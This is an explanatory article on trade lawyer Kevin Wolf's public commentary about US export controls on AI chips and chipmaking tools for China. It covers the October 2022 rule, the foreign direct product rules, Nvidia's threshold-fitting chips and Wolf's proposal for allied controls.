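# Kevin Wolf's podcast and think-tank appearances on AI chip export controls

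## Who is Kevin Wolf, and where has he spoken about chip export controls?

Kevin Wolf is an American trade lawyer and former US Commerce Department official. He works on export controls, the rules that require government permission to send certain goods, software, technology or services to certain places or users, or for certain uses. Since October 2022, the United States has relied on these rules to keep advanced AI chips and the machines that make them out of China. The rules are long and hard to read, and Wolf has spent much of the time since then explaining them on podcasts, on think-tank panels and before congressional committees.

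Wolf was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2010 to 2017. He ran licensing and related work at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces controls on commercial and dual-use items. A dual-use item is a commercial product that also has military uses, and a licence is government permission to export a controlled item. His main project was Export Control Reform, which Microwave Journal's *Executive Interview* called a seven-year effort across several agencies to rewrite the defence trade controls and most of the dual-use ones. The reform was mostly about defence trade with allies, not chips, but Wolf also created some of the legal tools that later governments used to control chips. He told Schneider in *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf*, a transcript from the podcast ChinaTalk, that he created two foreign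 direct product rules, one for satellites and one for military items. A foreign direct product rule applies US controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

Wolf is now a partner at the law firm Akin. Older recordings and testimony also introduce him as a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank, but that title is out of date. CSET's biography of him, *Kevin Wolf*, now says that he "was" a fellow but gives no end date. He still used the title in testimony in May 2024. By November 2025, the witness list in House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Export Control Loopholes* (2025) identified him only as an Akin partner.

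### Whom he works for

Wolf's clients include companies that these rules restrict. Akin's biography of him, *Kevin J. Wolf*, says that he advises US semiconductor companies on complying with the rules, including in their dealings with firms on the Entity List, the BIS list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses. Schneider told readers in October 2022 that Wolf represented many of the firms that the new chip rule had hit. Wolf (2024) acknowledged this work in *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, a body that advises Congress. He called himself "counsel to many US companies", but said that his views were his own and that he was not arguing for or against any change in the rules on anyone's behalf.

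There is no particular reason to doubt Wolf's disclaimer about whom he is speaking for, but three decades of advising exporters have also shaped what he notices. He uses the word "counterproductive" in nearly everything he says about controls, and in his 2024 testimony he ties it to whether the regulatory playing field is level for US industry. That definition would also suit a US toolmaker. His main recommendation, that allied countries adopt the same controls as the United States, would put his clients' foreign competitors under the limits his clients already face.

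That doesn't make the recommendation wrong. Dean Ball, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, appeared alongside Wolf at the November 2025 hearing and made a similar complaint. According to Medill on the Hill's *House committee warns export control loopholes are accelerating China’s chipmaking* (2025), Ball said that restricting American tools while allied firms keep selling theirs reduces US companies' revenue and still lets China advance. Claims about what hurts US firms and which effects fade with time are worth checking against another source such as Ball, or against later events, before relying on Wolf alone.

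Wolf is a much safer guide to what a rule requires, since anyone can check him against the text and his clients pay him to get it right. He also deserves some extra credit when he argues for things that would make his clients' lives harder. He wants a wider definition of national security than the one he administered, and at the 2025 hearing he urged Congress to find BIS more technical experts, Mandarin speakers and people with intelligence experience, though as a former BIS official he is not quite disinterested in its staffing. His claims that rest on private knowledge need the most care. In 2024 he reported that many people in allied countries suspect the controls exist to help particular American companies. He said that, as counsel to many of those companies, he could confirm this was untrue, and he may be right, but nobody outside those conversations can check.

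### The record of his appearances

The rules have changed almost every year, so Wolf's judgements mean little without their dates, and several of those dates take some work to determine.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, posted *Getting Export Controls Right, With Kevin Wolf* on 2 October 2023, but the recording dates from late 2022. In it, Wolf places a speech by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, in "September of this year", and Sullivan gave that speech in September 2022. Wolf also discusses news reports that Japan and the Netherlands might adopt controls of their own, which both had done by the end of summer 2023. The new chip rule was therefore at most a few months old when Wolf predicted it would be "very effective", though a listener who relies on the posting date would think he had a year of results to go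 on.

The host of ChinaTalk's *New Tech Export Controls with Kevin Wolf* gives the recording date as Sunday 9 October 2022, two days after the October 2022 controls came out. Wolf had already been on the economics podcast Trade Talks, according to Akin's *Kevin Wolf Speaks with Trade Talks for Podcast* (2020), and he returned to it a few weeks after ChinaTalk, according to Akin's *Kevin Wolf Discusses Export Controls and Chinese Semiconductor Co’s* (2022). Silverado's *How America Pulled the Plug on China’s Chips Sector*, an episode of Dmitri Alperovitch's podcast Geopolitics Decanted, is undated, but its speakers discuss the October 2022 controls as the latest news.

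*What's next in US export controls targeting China*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, is undated. The United States Studies Centre in Sydney doesn't date its panel either, but the organisers asked what "the new Trump administration" would do, which suggests late 2024 or early 2025. The US State Department supported Wolf's trip, which is relevant because he was discussing American policy with an allied audience. TaiwanPlus' *How Export Controls Became Washington’s Favorite National Security Tool* appears to date from 17 December 2025.

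| Date | Where | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Trade Talks | Huawei, the chipmaker SMIC and the Entity List |
| 8 September 2021 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | The need to say what "national security" means |
| 9 October 2022 | ChinaTalk | The new chip rule, part by part |
| Probably autumn 2022 | Geopolitics Decanted, from Silverado | The same rule |
| About 2 November 2022 | Trade Talks | How controls on China developed |
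| Late 2022 (posted October 2023) | ITIF | Definition, history, prospects with allies |
| 28 February 2023 | Senate Banking Committee | Making controls more effective |
| 20 April 2023 | Geoeconomic Agenda podcast | Present and future of US policy |
| 11 May 2023 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Review of BIS |
| 23 May 2024 | US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Limiting China's access to key technologies |
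| Undated | MERICS, episode 214, with Rebecca Arcesati | What comes next, and the role of partner countries |
| Probably late 2024 or early 2025 | United States Studies Centre, with Alan Dupont | Chips, AI models and allied coordination |
| 20 November 2025 | House Foreign Affairs subcommittee | Loopholes for chipmaking tools |
| About 17 December 2025 | TaiwanPlus | Chip thresholds and recent deals with Beijing |

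He has also taken part in events with Gregory Allen at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. The TaiwanPlus interview is his latest known appearance, so he has no known comments on anything BIS did in 2026.

### One sentence, three verbs

On the ITIF podcast, Wolf said his whole career "boils down to one sentence". Lightly edited, the sentence is that export controls govern the export, re-export and transfer of commodities, software, technology and sometimes services to particular destinations, end users and end uses, to achieve national security or foreign policy aims.

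An export leaves the United States, a re-export goes from one foreign country to another, and a transfer happens within a single foreign country when an item passes to a new user or a new use. Commodities are physical objects, and services are acts of help. Technology has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech and refers to the information needed to do something, such as a chip design or a manufacturing recipe. Wolf (2023), in *Testimony before the Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, gave a written version that adds "by U.S. and foreign persons", which means that a company with no American staff can still break an American export control.

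An export can require a licence because of its destination, its end user or its end use, and any one of these is enough. On ChinaTalk, Wolf called them the three legs of a stool. For example, an American distributor selling an Nvidia H200, an AI chip, to a university in Shanghai would need a licence because of the destination alone. According to *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a client note from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the H200 needs a licence if it is going to China or to any organisation headquartered there. The distributor would therefore still need a licence to deliver the chip to the university's office in Singapore.

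Until January 2026, BIS reviewed such licence applications under a presumption of denial. It then began judging them case by case, as Roy (2026) reported in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. The distributor still had to apply for a licence after the change, but its odds of getting one had changed.

If the distributor were selling a cheap chip that appears on no control list instead of the H200, the destination would no longer matter. It would still need a licence if the university were on the Entity List, because of the end user. Even if the university were not on that list, the distributor would need a licence if it knew that a laboratory there wanted the chip for developing a missile, because of the end use. In his 2023 testimony, Wolf traced these "catch-all" controls, which cover unlisted goods going to weapons projects, back to the early 1990s. The October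 2022 rule added certain supercomputers to the forbidden uses.

Wolf's sentence doesn't fit remote access well. A Chinese customer can rent time over the internet on a chip in a data centre outside China, without anyone exporting, re-exporting or transferring the chip. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reported in November 2026 that a new Commerce Department rule restricts this kind of access for Chinese companies. Wolf's "sometimes services" leaves room for it, but his definition is mainly about things that move.

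### From the Cold War to the 2018 statute

Wolf has spent the most time on the last part of his sentence, about national security. He regards "national security" as a subjective term whose meaning has changed twice during his career. He tells this story in much the same order nearly everywhere, including in a video interview with Foreign Policy magazine that Akin has summarised.

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used export controls to contain the Soviet bloc as a whole. They worked through a committee called COCOM and coordinated even on individual licences. After the Soviet collapse, they narrowed the controls to items with some identifiable link to weapons. Four standing groups, known as the export control regimes, now list these items: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group (chemical and biological weapons), the Missile Technology Control Regime and the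 Wassenaar Arrangement (conventional arms and dual-use items), which dates from 1996. Members agree on the lists, but each government decides for itself whether to grant a licence.

Wolf described on the ITIF podcast how his office prepared its yearly proposals to the regimes. Officials worked backwards from a weapon to the commercial components it could not do without. For a military radar, they would identify a type of microwave circuit also used in 5G phone networks, then propose a control on that circuit above some level of performance. Wolf calls such controls "classical", and most allied countries' laws still allow little else.

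The regimes work by consensus, so any member can block a change. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group. According to Wolf's 2024 testimony, Russia and others began blocking new dual-use listings at Wassenaar in 2021.

Wolf also insists, in the late 2022 recording, that his office kept economics out of licensing. Officials would refuse a sale worth billions if it would harm the armed forces, and they would not refuse a sale merely because it was small. Their mantra was "We do not pick winners and losers." This is a former official's simplified account of his own agency, and he concedes exceptions to the weapons-first pattern, including commercial satellites and high-performance computers. But the general pattern is hard to dispute, and it explains why so many allied officials found the later chip controls strange.

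For Wolf, the turning point came around 2015. China had published its Made in China 2025 industrial plan, and evidence was growing that the Chinese government required commercial companies to help modernise its armed forces, a policy known as military-civil fusion. Export controls that sorted goods into civil and military were hard to apply to a country that was deliberately mixing the two. In their last months in office, Wolf and his colleagues presented a report on roughly $150 billion of investment in China's semiconductor industry.

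Congress responded in August 2018 by passing the Export Control Reform Act, which both parties and Wolf supported. The act gives BIS its authority and writes the classical controls into law. It also directed agencies to keep identifying "emerging and foundational" technologies that are essential to national security but are not on the regimes' lists. It did not define national security for those technologies. Wolf recalled on the ITIF podcast that there were almost as many definitions as people.

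He considers this a serious gap because he thinks the first rule of regulation is to define the problem. The gap was never a legal obstacle, though, because the act, by his own account in 2023, also lets the executive branch control items, users and uses for national security purposes "however defined". Wolf (2021), in *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, told the US-China commission that almost no other country has powers that broad. The act does offer some guidance. According to one passage, which he quotes in a footnote to the 2023 testimony, national security depends on American technological leadership, which requires US firms to be competitive in world markets. This reintroduces some of the economic considerations that his office had tried to exclude, though only as a reason for restraint.

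The first Trump administration asked the public what "emerging" and "foundational" should mean but never settled on an answer. Even so, in August 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment if they were going to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. Wolf sees that step as the model for the major controls that followed. The Biden administration didn't offer a definition in its first year either. In Wolf's view, Sullivan's September 2022 speech finally provided one, and three weeks later BIS turned it into the October 7 rule, which restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking tools for China.

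## How does he say BIS writes a rule, and how does the rule reach a chip?

On podcasts and in testimony, Wolf has explained different parts of how BIS writes a rule. Together, they make up five steps: officials define the problem, choose a legal authority, draft the text, clear it with other departments and publish it. He usually uses the October 7 rule as his example, which makes his account easy to check.

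### From a problem to a published text

Well before the chip rule existed, Wolf urged officials to define the problem first. At a webinar in April 2021, he suggested that the United States start by identifying its new security concerns, according to Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted in Export Compliance Daily on US Export Controls Strategies* (2021). In his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls* (2023), he added that he did not want a lawyer's definition of "national security". Threats change quickly, and officials reasonably fear limiting their own options. He wanted a clear statement of what the controls should achieve, because agency staff "will flounder" without one.

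Wolf's model is a speech that Defense Secretary Robert Gates gave early in the Obama administration, setting out the aims of Export Control Reform. Wolf and his colleagues went back to it whenever they doubted that an effort was on the right track. Sullivan's speech served the same purpose for the October 7 rule. Wolf told Schneider the problem was that China had mobilised vast resources to modernise its armed forces and was pursuing advanced computing and chipmaking to do it.

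The legal authority BIS chooses for a rule determines whether the public sees the rule before it takes effect. Section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers emerging and foundational technologies, requires BIS to give notice and take comments first. The act's general powers carry no such requirement, and BIS used them for the October 7 rule. In the rule's published text, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS explained that it was avoiding section 1758 because of the "urgent need" to counter China's actions. Wolf told Schneider that the rule was "all about" emerging and foundational technologies anyway.

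The draft, which ran to more than 100 pages, then had to go through interagency review. Wolf said nothing leaves BIS until at least the departments of Commerce, Defense, State and Energy have reviewed it, commented and cleared it. He said this is why rules are sometimes inconsistent, since more than one person works on a text this big.

He offered no example, but the Bureau of Industry and Security text has a few small ones. One sentence in the amended regulations lists the same entry for chipmaking tools twice. Elsewhere the regulations refer to exports "to or within the China", which looks like a late substitution for "the PRC". *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2022), a public briefing by the official who then held Wolf's old job, contains a more confusing error. She correctly gave the threshold for one type of memory chip as 128 layers or more,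 then told exporters that the control applied "at or below" that level. Nobody outside the government can tell whether clearance caused any of these errors, but a few weeks of public comment would probably have caught them.

### Comment or surprise

Wolf told Schneider that because BIS skipped comment and put parts of the rule into effect immediately, companies had no chance to think through unintended consequences or the effects on supply chains. He called this "awkward" but understood why BIS had done it. If officials reveal their plans too openly, companies rush out shipments of whatever they expect BIS to control, and buyers stockpile. He described this as a constant dilemma in export controls.

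Wolf inferred the stockpiling motive and qualified it with "probably", while BIS itself cited urgency. By February 2023, he was telling senators without hedging that BIS had avoided the emerging-technology provisions so that it would not need to seek comments first. He said that whether BIS should have published a proposal instead was a separate discussion.

BIS chose an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The controls on tools and factories began on 7 October, the limits on Americans' activities on 12 October, and the controls on chips and supercomputers on 21 October. By her briefing on 13 October, Kendler had received more than 100 questions. Some companies wanted to know whether Americans working in foreign chip plants counted as "US persons", a basic question that was still open after the control had taken effect.

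Skipping comment didn't prevent all stockpiling either. Nvidia and AMD had announced weeks earlier that BIS was requiring licences for their best AI chips. A questioner at the briefing pointed out that companies building those chips into computers had not received letters requiring licences. Kendler confirmed that, under the new rule, they could ship the computers to China without a licence until 21 October. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) says more broadly that BIS takes so long to develop controls that Chinese firms can often anticipate them, and that its temporary licences then give them more time to buy. Wolf's argument for surprise is good, but BIS only partly achieved that surprise.

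### Choosing among the three legs

Wolf considers a list the natural tool when BIS can describe an item by its technical traits and realistically control its sale. When an item is too widely available for that, he told senators, regulators should consider controls on particular users, uses, or both.

End-user controls are precise, but they depend on company names, which can change. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei sold to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS did not put Honor on the Entity List, so it could resume working with American suppliers. End-use controls don't require names, but they depend on what the seller knows about how the buyer will use the product, and a seller may prefer not to find out.

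The October 7 rule uses all three legs and also limits what Americans may do. It reaches much further back along the supply chain than older controls did. In his 2023 testimony, Wolf listed the layers: the advanced computers used to design military items, the chips inside those computers, the machines that make the chips, the parts that go into the machines, and Americans' help in developing, producing and repairing the machines.

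### An AI chip

The October 7 rule added an entry for advanced chips to the Commerce Control List, BIS's catalogue of controlled items. According to Kendler, the entry covered chips that could both perform more than 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a format common in AI work, and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second figure as 600 "or more". Under that wording, Nvidia's A100, an AI chip the company was selling in China before the rule, met the data-exchange threshold because its link ran at exactly 600.

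The A100 therefore needed a licence for export to China or Hong Kong, and BIS would presume denial. A computer containing the chip also needed a licence. Wolf told Schneider it was unusual for an entry of this kind to apply to a single country. Most listed items need a licence for the whole world, or for everywhere except allies, because the classical controls are based on what the item is rather than who is buying it.

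If a foundry in Taiwan makes the chip, it may never enter the United States at all. A foundry is a factory that manufactures chips for other companies to sell, and this is where the foreign direct product rule comes in. The version for advanced chips applies if three things are true:

1. The chip meets the performance tests.
2. It is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or it comes from a plant that is, or that has a major component that is.
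3. The seller knows that the chip is going to China, or into a computer or other equipment that is going there.

The condition about plants accounts for most of the rule's reach, since an American machine on the production line can be enough to satisfy it. Wolf said of the earlier Huawei version in the New York Times Magazine, in a remark that CSET reproduced, that "every foundry on the planet uses U.S. tools at least in part." If he is right, US technology is nearly always present, and in practice the rule's application depends on how powerful the chip is and where it is going. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies design and foreign foundries make for them.

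A slower chip would fall outside the list but could still need a licence because of its buyer or its use in a supercomputer in China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations a second.) For buyers, BIS extended the controls on 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List to more foreign-made goods. These organisations included the National University of Defense Technology and several national supercomputing centres.

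Wolf told Schneider that the rule created three new foreign direct product rules. BIS counts two new ones, one for advanced chips and one for supercomputers, plus an expansion of an existing one for those 28 organisations. The transcript is confusing here because Wolf goes straight from the third rule to the Unverified List, which is a separate measure.

### A machine for a Chinese factory

Suppose an American company wants to ship a deposition machine, which lays thin films on silicon wafers, to a chip factory in China. It first has to check whether the machine is on the list. Wolf recalled that the rule added 11 types of tool, which he thought were generally for deposition. Kendler described the new entries as tools essential for high-end chips and made only in the United States. A listed machine needs a licence whichever Chinese factory is buying it.

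If the machine isn't listed, the exporter has to find out what the factory makes. The rule sets separate thresholds for logic chips, which process data; DRAM, a computer's working memory; and NAND, the flash memory that keeps data when the power is off. Wolf described them well from memory two days after the rule came out. The BIS column below follows Kendler's briefing and a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022).

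| What the factory makes | Wolf on ChinaTalk | BIS |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Non-planar, or 16 nanometres or smaller | Non-planar, of 16 or 14 nanometres or below |
| DRAM | 18 nanometres or smaller | 18 nanometres half-pitch or less |
| NAND | No number given | 128 layers or more |

"Non-planar" transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it, and "half-pitch" is half the distance between repeating features. The only real difference between Wolf's version and the BIS summaries is in the logic row, where Wolf gave two alternatives and the summaries combine them. This rarely matters, because most chipmakers switched to non-planar transistors at about the size given in that row.

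If the factory meets any one of the thresholds, the exporter needs a licence for anything subject to US export controls that will help it develop or make chips, including ordinary parts. BIS presumes denial, but decides case by case if the factory belongs to a company based in the United States or certain allied countries. Wolf told Schneider that an exporter who doesn't know how advanced the factory is must either get a licence or establish that the factory is not making any of these chips. A separate control covers items for Chinese companies that are trying to build their own chipmaking machines.

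### What Americans may not do

A Japanese machine with no American technology in it would fall outside these rules, but since 12 October 2022 "US persons" have needed a licence to ship such items to an advanced Chinese factory, arrange their shipment, or install or service them there. The term covers American citizens and permanent residents wherever they work, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone physically in the United States.

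The Export Control Reform Act lets BIS control Americans' support for nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons and foreign military intelligence, but these controls generally apply only to people who know they are contributing to such things. In the October 7 rule, BIS gave public notice that support for advanced chipmaking in China could contribute to weapons of this kind. An American engineer therefore needs a licence to support that chipmaking even if he has no way of knowing what the chips are for.

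Wolf called the idea "quite creative and novel". Schneider asked him whether an American firm could get around it by setting up "a little hive of non-Americans" to do the selling. Wolf said no, because making those arrangements would itself be a form of support. But a foreign company that uses no American technology and involves no Americans in the work can carry on as before, and Wolf bases much of his case for allied controls on that gap.

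BIS expected the whole rule to generate about 1,700 extra licence applications a year, including 1,600 for the listed chips and computers and only five from the main limit on US persons. The limit could still affect many people. Wolf has noted of older controls on sales to the Chinese military that exporters who expect a refusal usually don't apply.

### The Unverified List

On the same day, BIS issued a separate rule about companies it had been unable to check. American officials sometimes visit a foreign buyer to confirm that it is genuine and the goods are where they should be. If they can't complete the visit for reasons outside their control, BIS may put the buyer on the Unverified List. Wolf told Schneider he had added this rule himself, to press China and Russia to allow inspections.

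Being on the Unverified List makes it harder to export to a company but doesn't ban it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), exporters can no longer use licence exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without applying, for sales to a listed company. They must also get a signed statement from the company before shipping anything that doesn't need a licence. In those revisions, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations, including the memory chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), and removed nine others that it had verified.

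The new part was a deadline, which Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes as two 60-day periods. If officials request a check and can't complete it within 60 days, BIS puts the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check because of the company's own government, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began on 7 October and would end on 6 December 2022.

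Wolf told Schneider that such companies were "going to be moved" to the Entity List, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022) reported the same. But a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury has to approve the move by majority vote, while removing a company from the list takes a unanimous vote.

A company can therefore lose access to American goods because of something its government did. BIS acknowledged that the risk may arise from circumstances outside the company's control. When Schneider asked what would happen to the 31, Wolf said it was up to the Chinese government. He also said that BIS had only two inspectors in China, though no other country had any.

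### Designing a chip to fit the rule

The two tests for AI chips had a weakness because a chip needed a licence only if it met both. Nvidia responded to the October 7 rule with the A800 and H800, Chinese-market versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. This kept the new chips off the list regardless of how fast they calculated, so Nvidia could sell them without a licence to any Chinese customer that was not on the Entity List or building a supercomputer. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model.

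BIS had defined the controlled chip by two numbers, and Nvidia legally made a chip that did not meet one of them. According to TaiwanPlus's summary of his December 2025 interview, Wolf explained how officials set the thresholds. He cited Nvidia's experience under successive Biden and Trump rules to illustrate how firms lawfully design their products. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* calls this a loophole, but a fixed number lets an exporter know exactly what it may sell. If the rule instead banned chips that are "too useful" for AI, every company would have to guess which chips it covered.

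In October 2023, BIS replaced the test for link speed with total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The old limit of 300 trillion operations at 16 bits equals 4,800 on this scale, and BIS kept that as the new limit. According to Export Compliance Daily, a chip scoring as little as 1,600 could also need a licence if its performance density, meaning its score relative to its area, was high enough. A chipmaker could no longer avoid the rule by slowing the link or by dividing the same computing power among several smaller chips. BIS also created what CSIS calls a "gray zone" below the main limit, where a seller might have to notify the government first.

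Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had fewer processing cores than the H100 but kept fast memory, which made it well suited to running trained AI models. The Congressional Research Service reports that after BIS restricted the H20 in 2025, Nvidia began planning another chip, the B30, with a different type of memory.

Chinese companies can also get around the factory thresholds. The memory maker Changxin reportedly recalculated its chips' features so that they fell outside the October 2022 limits. BIS can keep changing the thresholds, but each change has to go through the four departments again, and companies can move faster. BIS took a year to close the gap that had allowed sales of the A800 and H800, and Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.

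## Why does he think controls by one country weaken over time?

Wolf thinks a unilateral control, meaning one that only the United States imposes, works well at first, then gradually stops working and ends up hurting the American companies that obey it. He worries about this more than about gaps like the one that allowed the A800. BIS can close such a gap on its own, even if it takes a year, but better drafting won't fix a control that other countries don't share.

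### From a head start to lost sales

Wolf judges controls by two tests, which he set out for a House subcommittee in May 2023 (Wolf, 2023, *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I*). He considers a control effective if it stops or hinders the buyers of concern from getting the item from any source. He considers it counterproductive if foreign competitors take the sales that American companies have to give up and use the income to out-innovate them or drive them out of the market.

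Unilateral controls usually pass the first test for a while because American companies dominate the controlled technologies. On the ITIF podcast, Wolf predicted that the October 7 rule would be very effective in the short and medium term, meaning that it would delay China's progress for a long time. He did not claim that the rule would stop that progress, since other countries eventually develop the same capability.

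Wolf also pointed out on the same podcast that rivals in Japan and the Netherlands had plenty of clever people, and that their own countries' laws didn't stop them from supplying the same Chinese factories.

The United States can control some of those sales through the foreign direct product rule and a related rule on foreign goods that contain American parts. But these rules give foreign companies a reason to "design out" American technology. If a Japanese toolmaker uses an American controller in its machines, for example, Washington may be able to restrict where they are sold, so the toolmaker has a reason to buy its controllers from a non-American supplier. It may switch even if the controller is harmless and the company has no plans to sell to a restricted factory, because it can't tell what the next rule will cover. Wolf told the House subcommittee that uncertainty about American policy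 is enough to make customers do this.

The American supplier then loses a customer and money it could have spent on research. Wolf told the US-China commission in May 2024 that American companies also have a reason to develop their next products abroad, without American content. If enough of them do, the United States loses the technological lead that made the control work.

Wolf argues that an export control justified only by helping American industry will "always eventually" hurt it, because no ally will join a control for that reason.

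Wolf told the commission that some unilateral controls are warranted, even for the long term, and he applies different standards to human rights controls and to items built for military use. But he said in Export Compliance Daily (2020) that "difficulties in getting quick or robust multilateral agreements" do not justify acting alone instead. Two years later he praised the unilateral October 7 rule as thoughtful and closely tailored. The two positions are compatible only if allies follow with their own controls, which is why he called their response the story to watch.

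Wolf's argument is hard to test because he gives no timetable. He says only that controls decay at different rates for different technologies, so a control that still worked after ten years wouldn't prove him wrong. He came closest to giving a date in May 2024, nineteen months after BIS issued the October 7 rule, when he said that the parts of it no ally had copied were "quickly becoming ineffective". He described his evidence on effectiveness as anecdotes and impressions, but said this conclusion needed no economic data because no other country had imposed such controls.

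A Japanese company may have the legal right to sell a machine but not have one to sell, or have only a poor one. But Wolf does want better evidence. He told the commission that BIS couldn't properly evaluate most of its controls, and he asked Congress to fund an office to do it.

### Why the allies didn't copy the American rules

Allied governments could solve much of this problem by adopting the same rules, but most lacked the legal power to do so. On the ITIF podcast, Wolf called their export control systems "sort of a time capsule" because they were still tied to the weapons-based lists of the 1990s.

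In May 2023 Wolf named three powers that BIS had and the allies did not, at least to the same extent. BIS could control items that the four regimes had never listed. It could restrict what American citizens did abroad even when their work had no direct connection to weapons of mass destruction. It could also single out companies for broad reasons of national security or foreign policy. A Dutch minister might therefore be able to restrict a machine by listing it but be unable to stop a Dutch engineer from repairing one in Shanghai.

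Wolf predicted the allies' response fairly well. In late 2022 he was optimistic that Japan and the Netherlands would do something, though he thought most people expected the allies to refuse. He also guessed that the two countries probably wouldn't restrict their own citizens' work in China. The controls both governments adopted in 2023 covered specific chipmaking tools, but not end uses, end users or services.

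Gregory Allen, the founding director of CSIS's AI centre, has studied the same problem separately. In *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, Allen and Goldston (2025) divide the relevant powers into the same four kinds as Wolf does: controls on listed items, end users, end uses and services. They examine the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and identify key gaps between the American and allied systems, so the problem Wolf described in 2023 remained after the Biden administration ended.

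Law is only part of the explanation. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 37 countries restricted exports of ordinary chips, civil aircraft parts and consumer electronics to Russia. None of these items fit the weapons-based lists, but governments found or created the authority to restrict them. They have moved much more slowly on China because many of their officials and companies don't see the same threat.

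Wolf told the US-China commission that people at conferences abroad often asked him what 128-layer memory chips had to do with nuclear weapons. He also reported hearing, "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Some people understood the American case but kept quiet because the unilateral controls were helping their own countries' companies, and new legal powers wouldn't change their minds.

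### A fifth export control regime

Wolf's main remedy is a new regime of close allies that would work alongside the existing four. He developed the idea with Emily Weinstein, then a research fellow at CSET. Their paper, *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*, argued that the response to Russia's invasion had created an opening for it. A summary of their webinar, CSET's *A New Export Control Regime for the 21st Century*, calls the members "techno-democracies". On the ITIF podcast, Wolf suggested that the regime have ten member countries or fewer.

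In his February 2023 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Wolf described four purposes for the new regime. It would control weapons-related items for which Russia can veto controls in the existing regimes, and it would cover strategic technologies outside those regimes' mandates, particularly for China and Russia. It would also cover items that governments use to abuse human rights. Finally, it would coordinate controls on unlisted goods and on services for particular users and uses, where American and allied rules differ most.

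There is some evidence that a smaller group of countries would work better. The Australia Group is the only existing regime without Russia, and it doesn't include China either. Wolf told the commission that it was also the only one to have made material changes to its controls in recent years, such as adding marine toxins and peptide synthesisers. The comparison isn't perfect, since governments agree more easily about toxins than about a profitable trade in chipmaking tools.

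His other precedent is foreign investment screening. In 2018 Congress told the administration to encourage allies to screen investments for security risks. By February 2023 more than 30 countries had created or strengthened screening systems, and Wolf told senators that Congress could use the same approach for export controls. Allied governments have less reason to adopt export controls, though, because these reduce their own companies' sales, while investment screening mostly affects foreign buyers.

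Wolf proposed that the United States and its allies first agree on the legal powers and resources an export control agency needs, then work with allied legislatures to provide them. He wanted a special envoy to do this full time. He also listed possible rewards for countries that joined, including easier access to American technology, lower tariffs and priority for G7 membership. He admitted that most of these were probably bad ideas for other reasons, but he thought the allies deserved something because they were more exposed to Chinese retaliation.

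China-US Focus questioned whether the plan was feasible, comparing it with COCOM, the Cold War committee. COCOM followed the Soviet blockade of Berlin, and by 1953 its membership matched NATO's, plus Japan. The plan has a real weakness by comparison, because Wolf's regime would need its members to agree on a threat that many of them doubt, whereas COCOM's members had already agreed on theirs.

By 2024 Wolf was willing to settle for less. Britain, France, Spain and Japan had each moved to control some quantum, chipmaking or 3D-printing items after Russia and others blocked those controls at Wassenaar. He called this a victory, though "not a tidy new export control regime with a catchy title". The four governments had got around Russia's veto, but they were still working within Wassenaar's weapons-related mandate and had not adopted the broader purpose Wolf wanted.

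### Catching the middlemen

A rule shared by allies achieves little if goods reach China through a distributor in a third country. In 2023 and 2024 Wolf asked for formal, much better-funded work with allies on data mining, investigating and coordinating enforcement, with particular attention to distributors and resellers. Without good data analysis and enforcement, he said, new rules are "wildly less effective".

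Investigators might, for example, search trade records for a small reseller whose orders jumped just after a new control, then find out where the goods went. It is hard for the US to coordinate with other governments because they often have to coordinate their own agencies first. BIS is almost unique in having its policy, licensing and enforcement staff in one bureau.

Wolf drew much of this view from the export controls on Russia. By May 2023, he told the House subcommittee, little was left to control except basic commercial goods, and the main problem was evasion through intermediaries.

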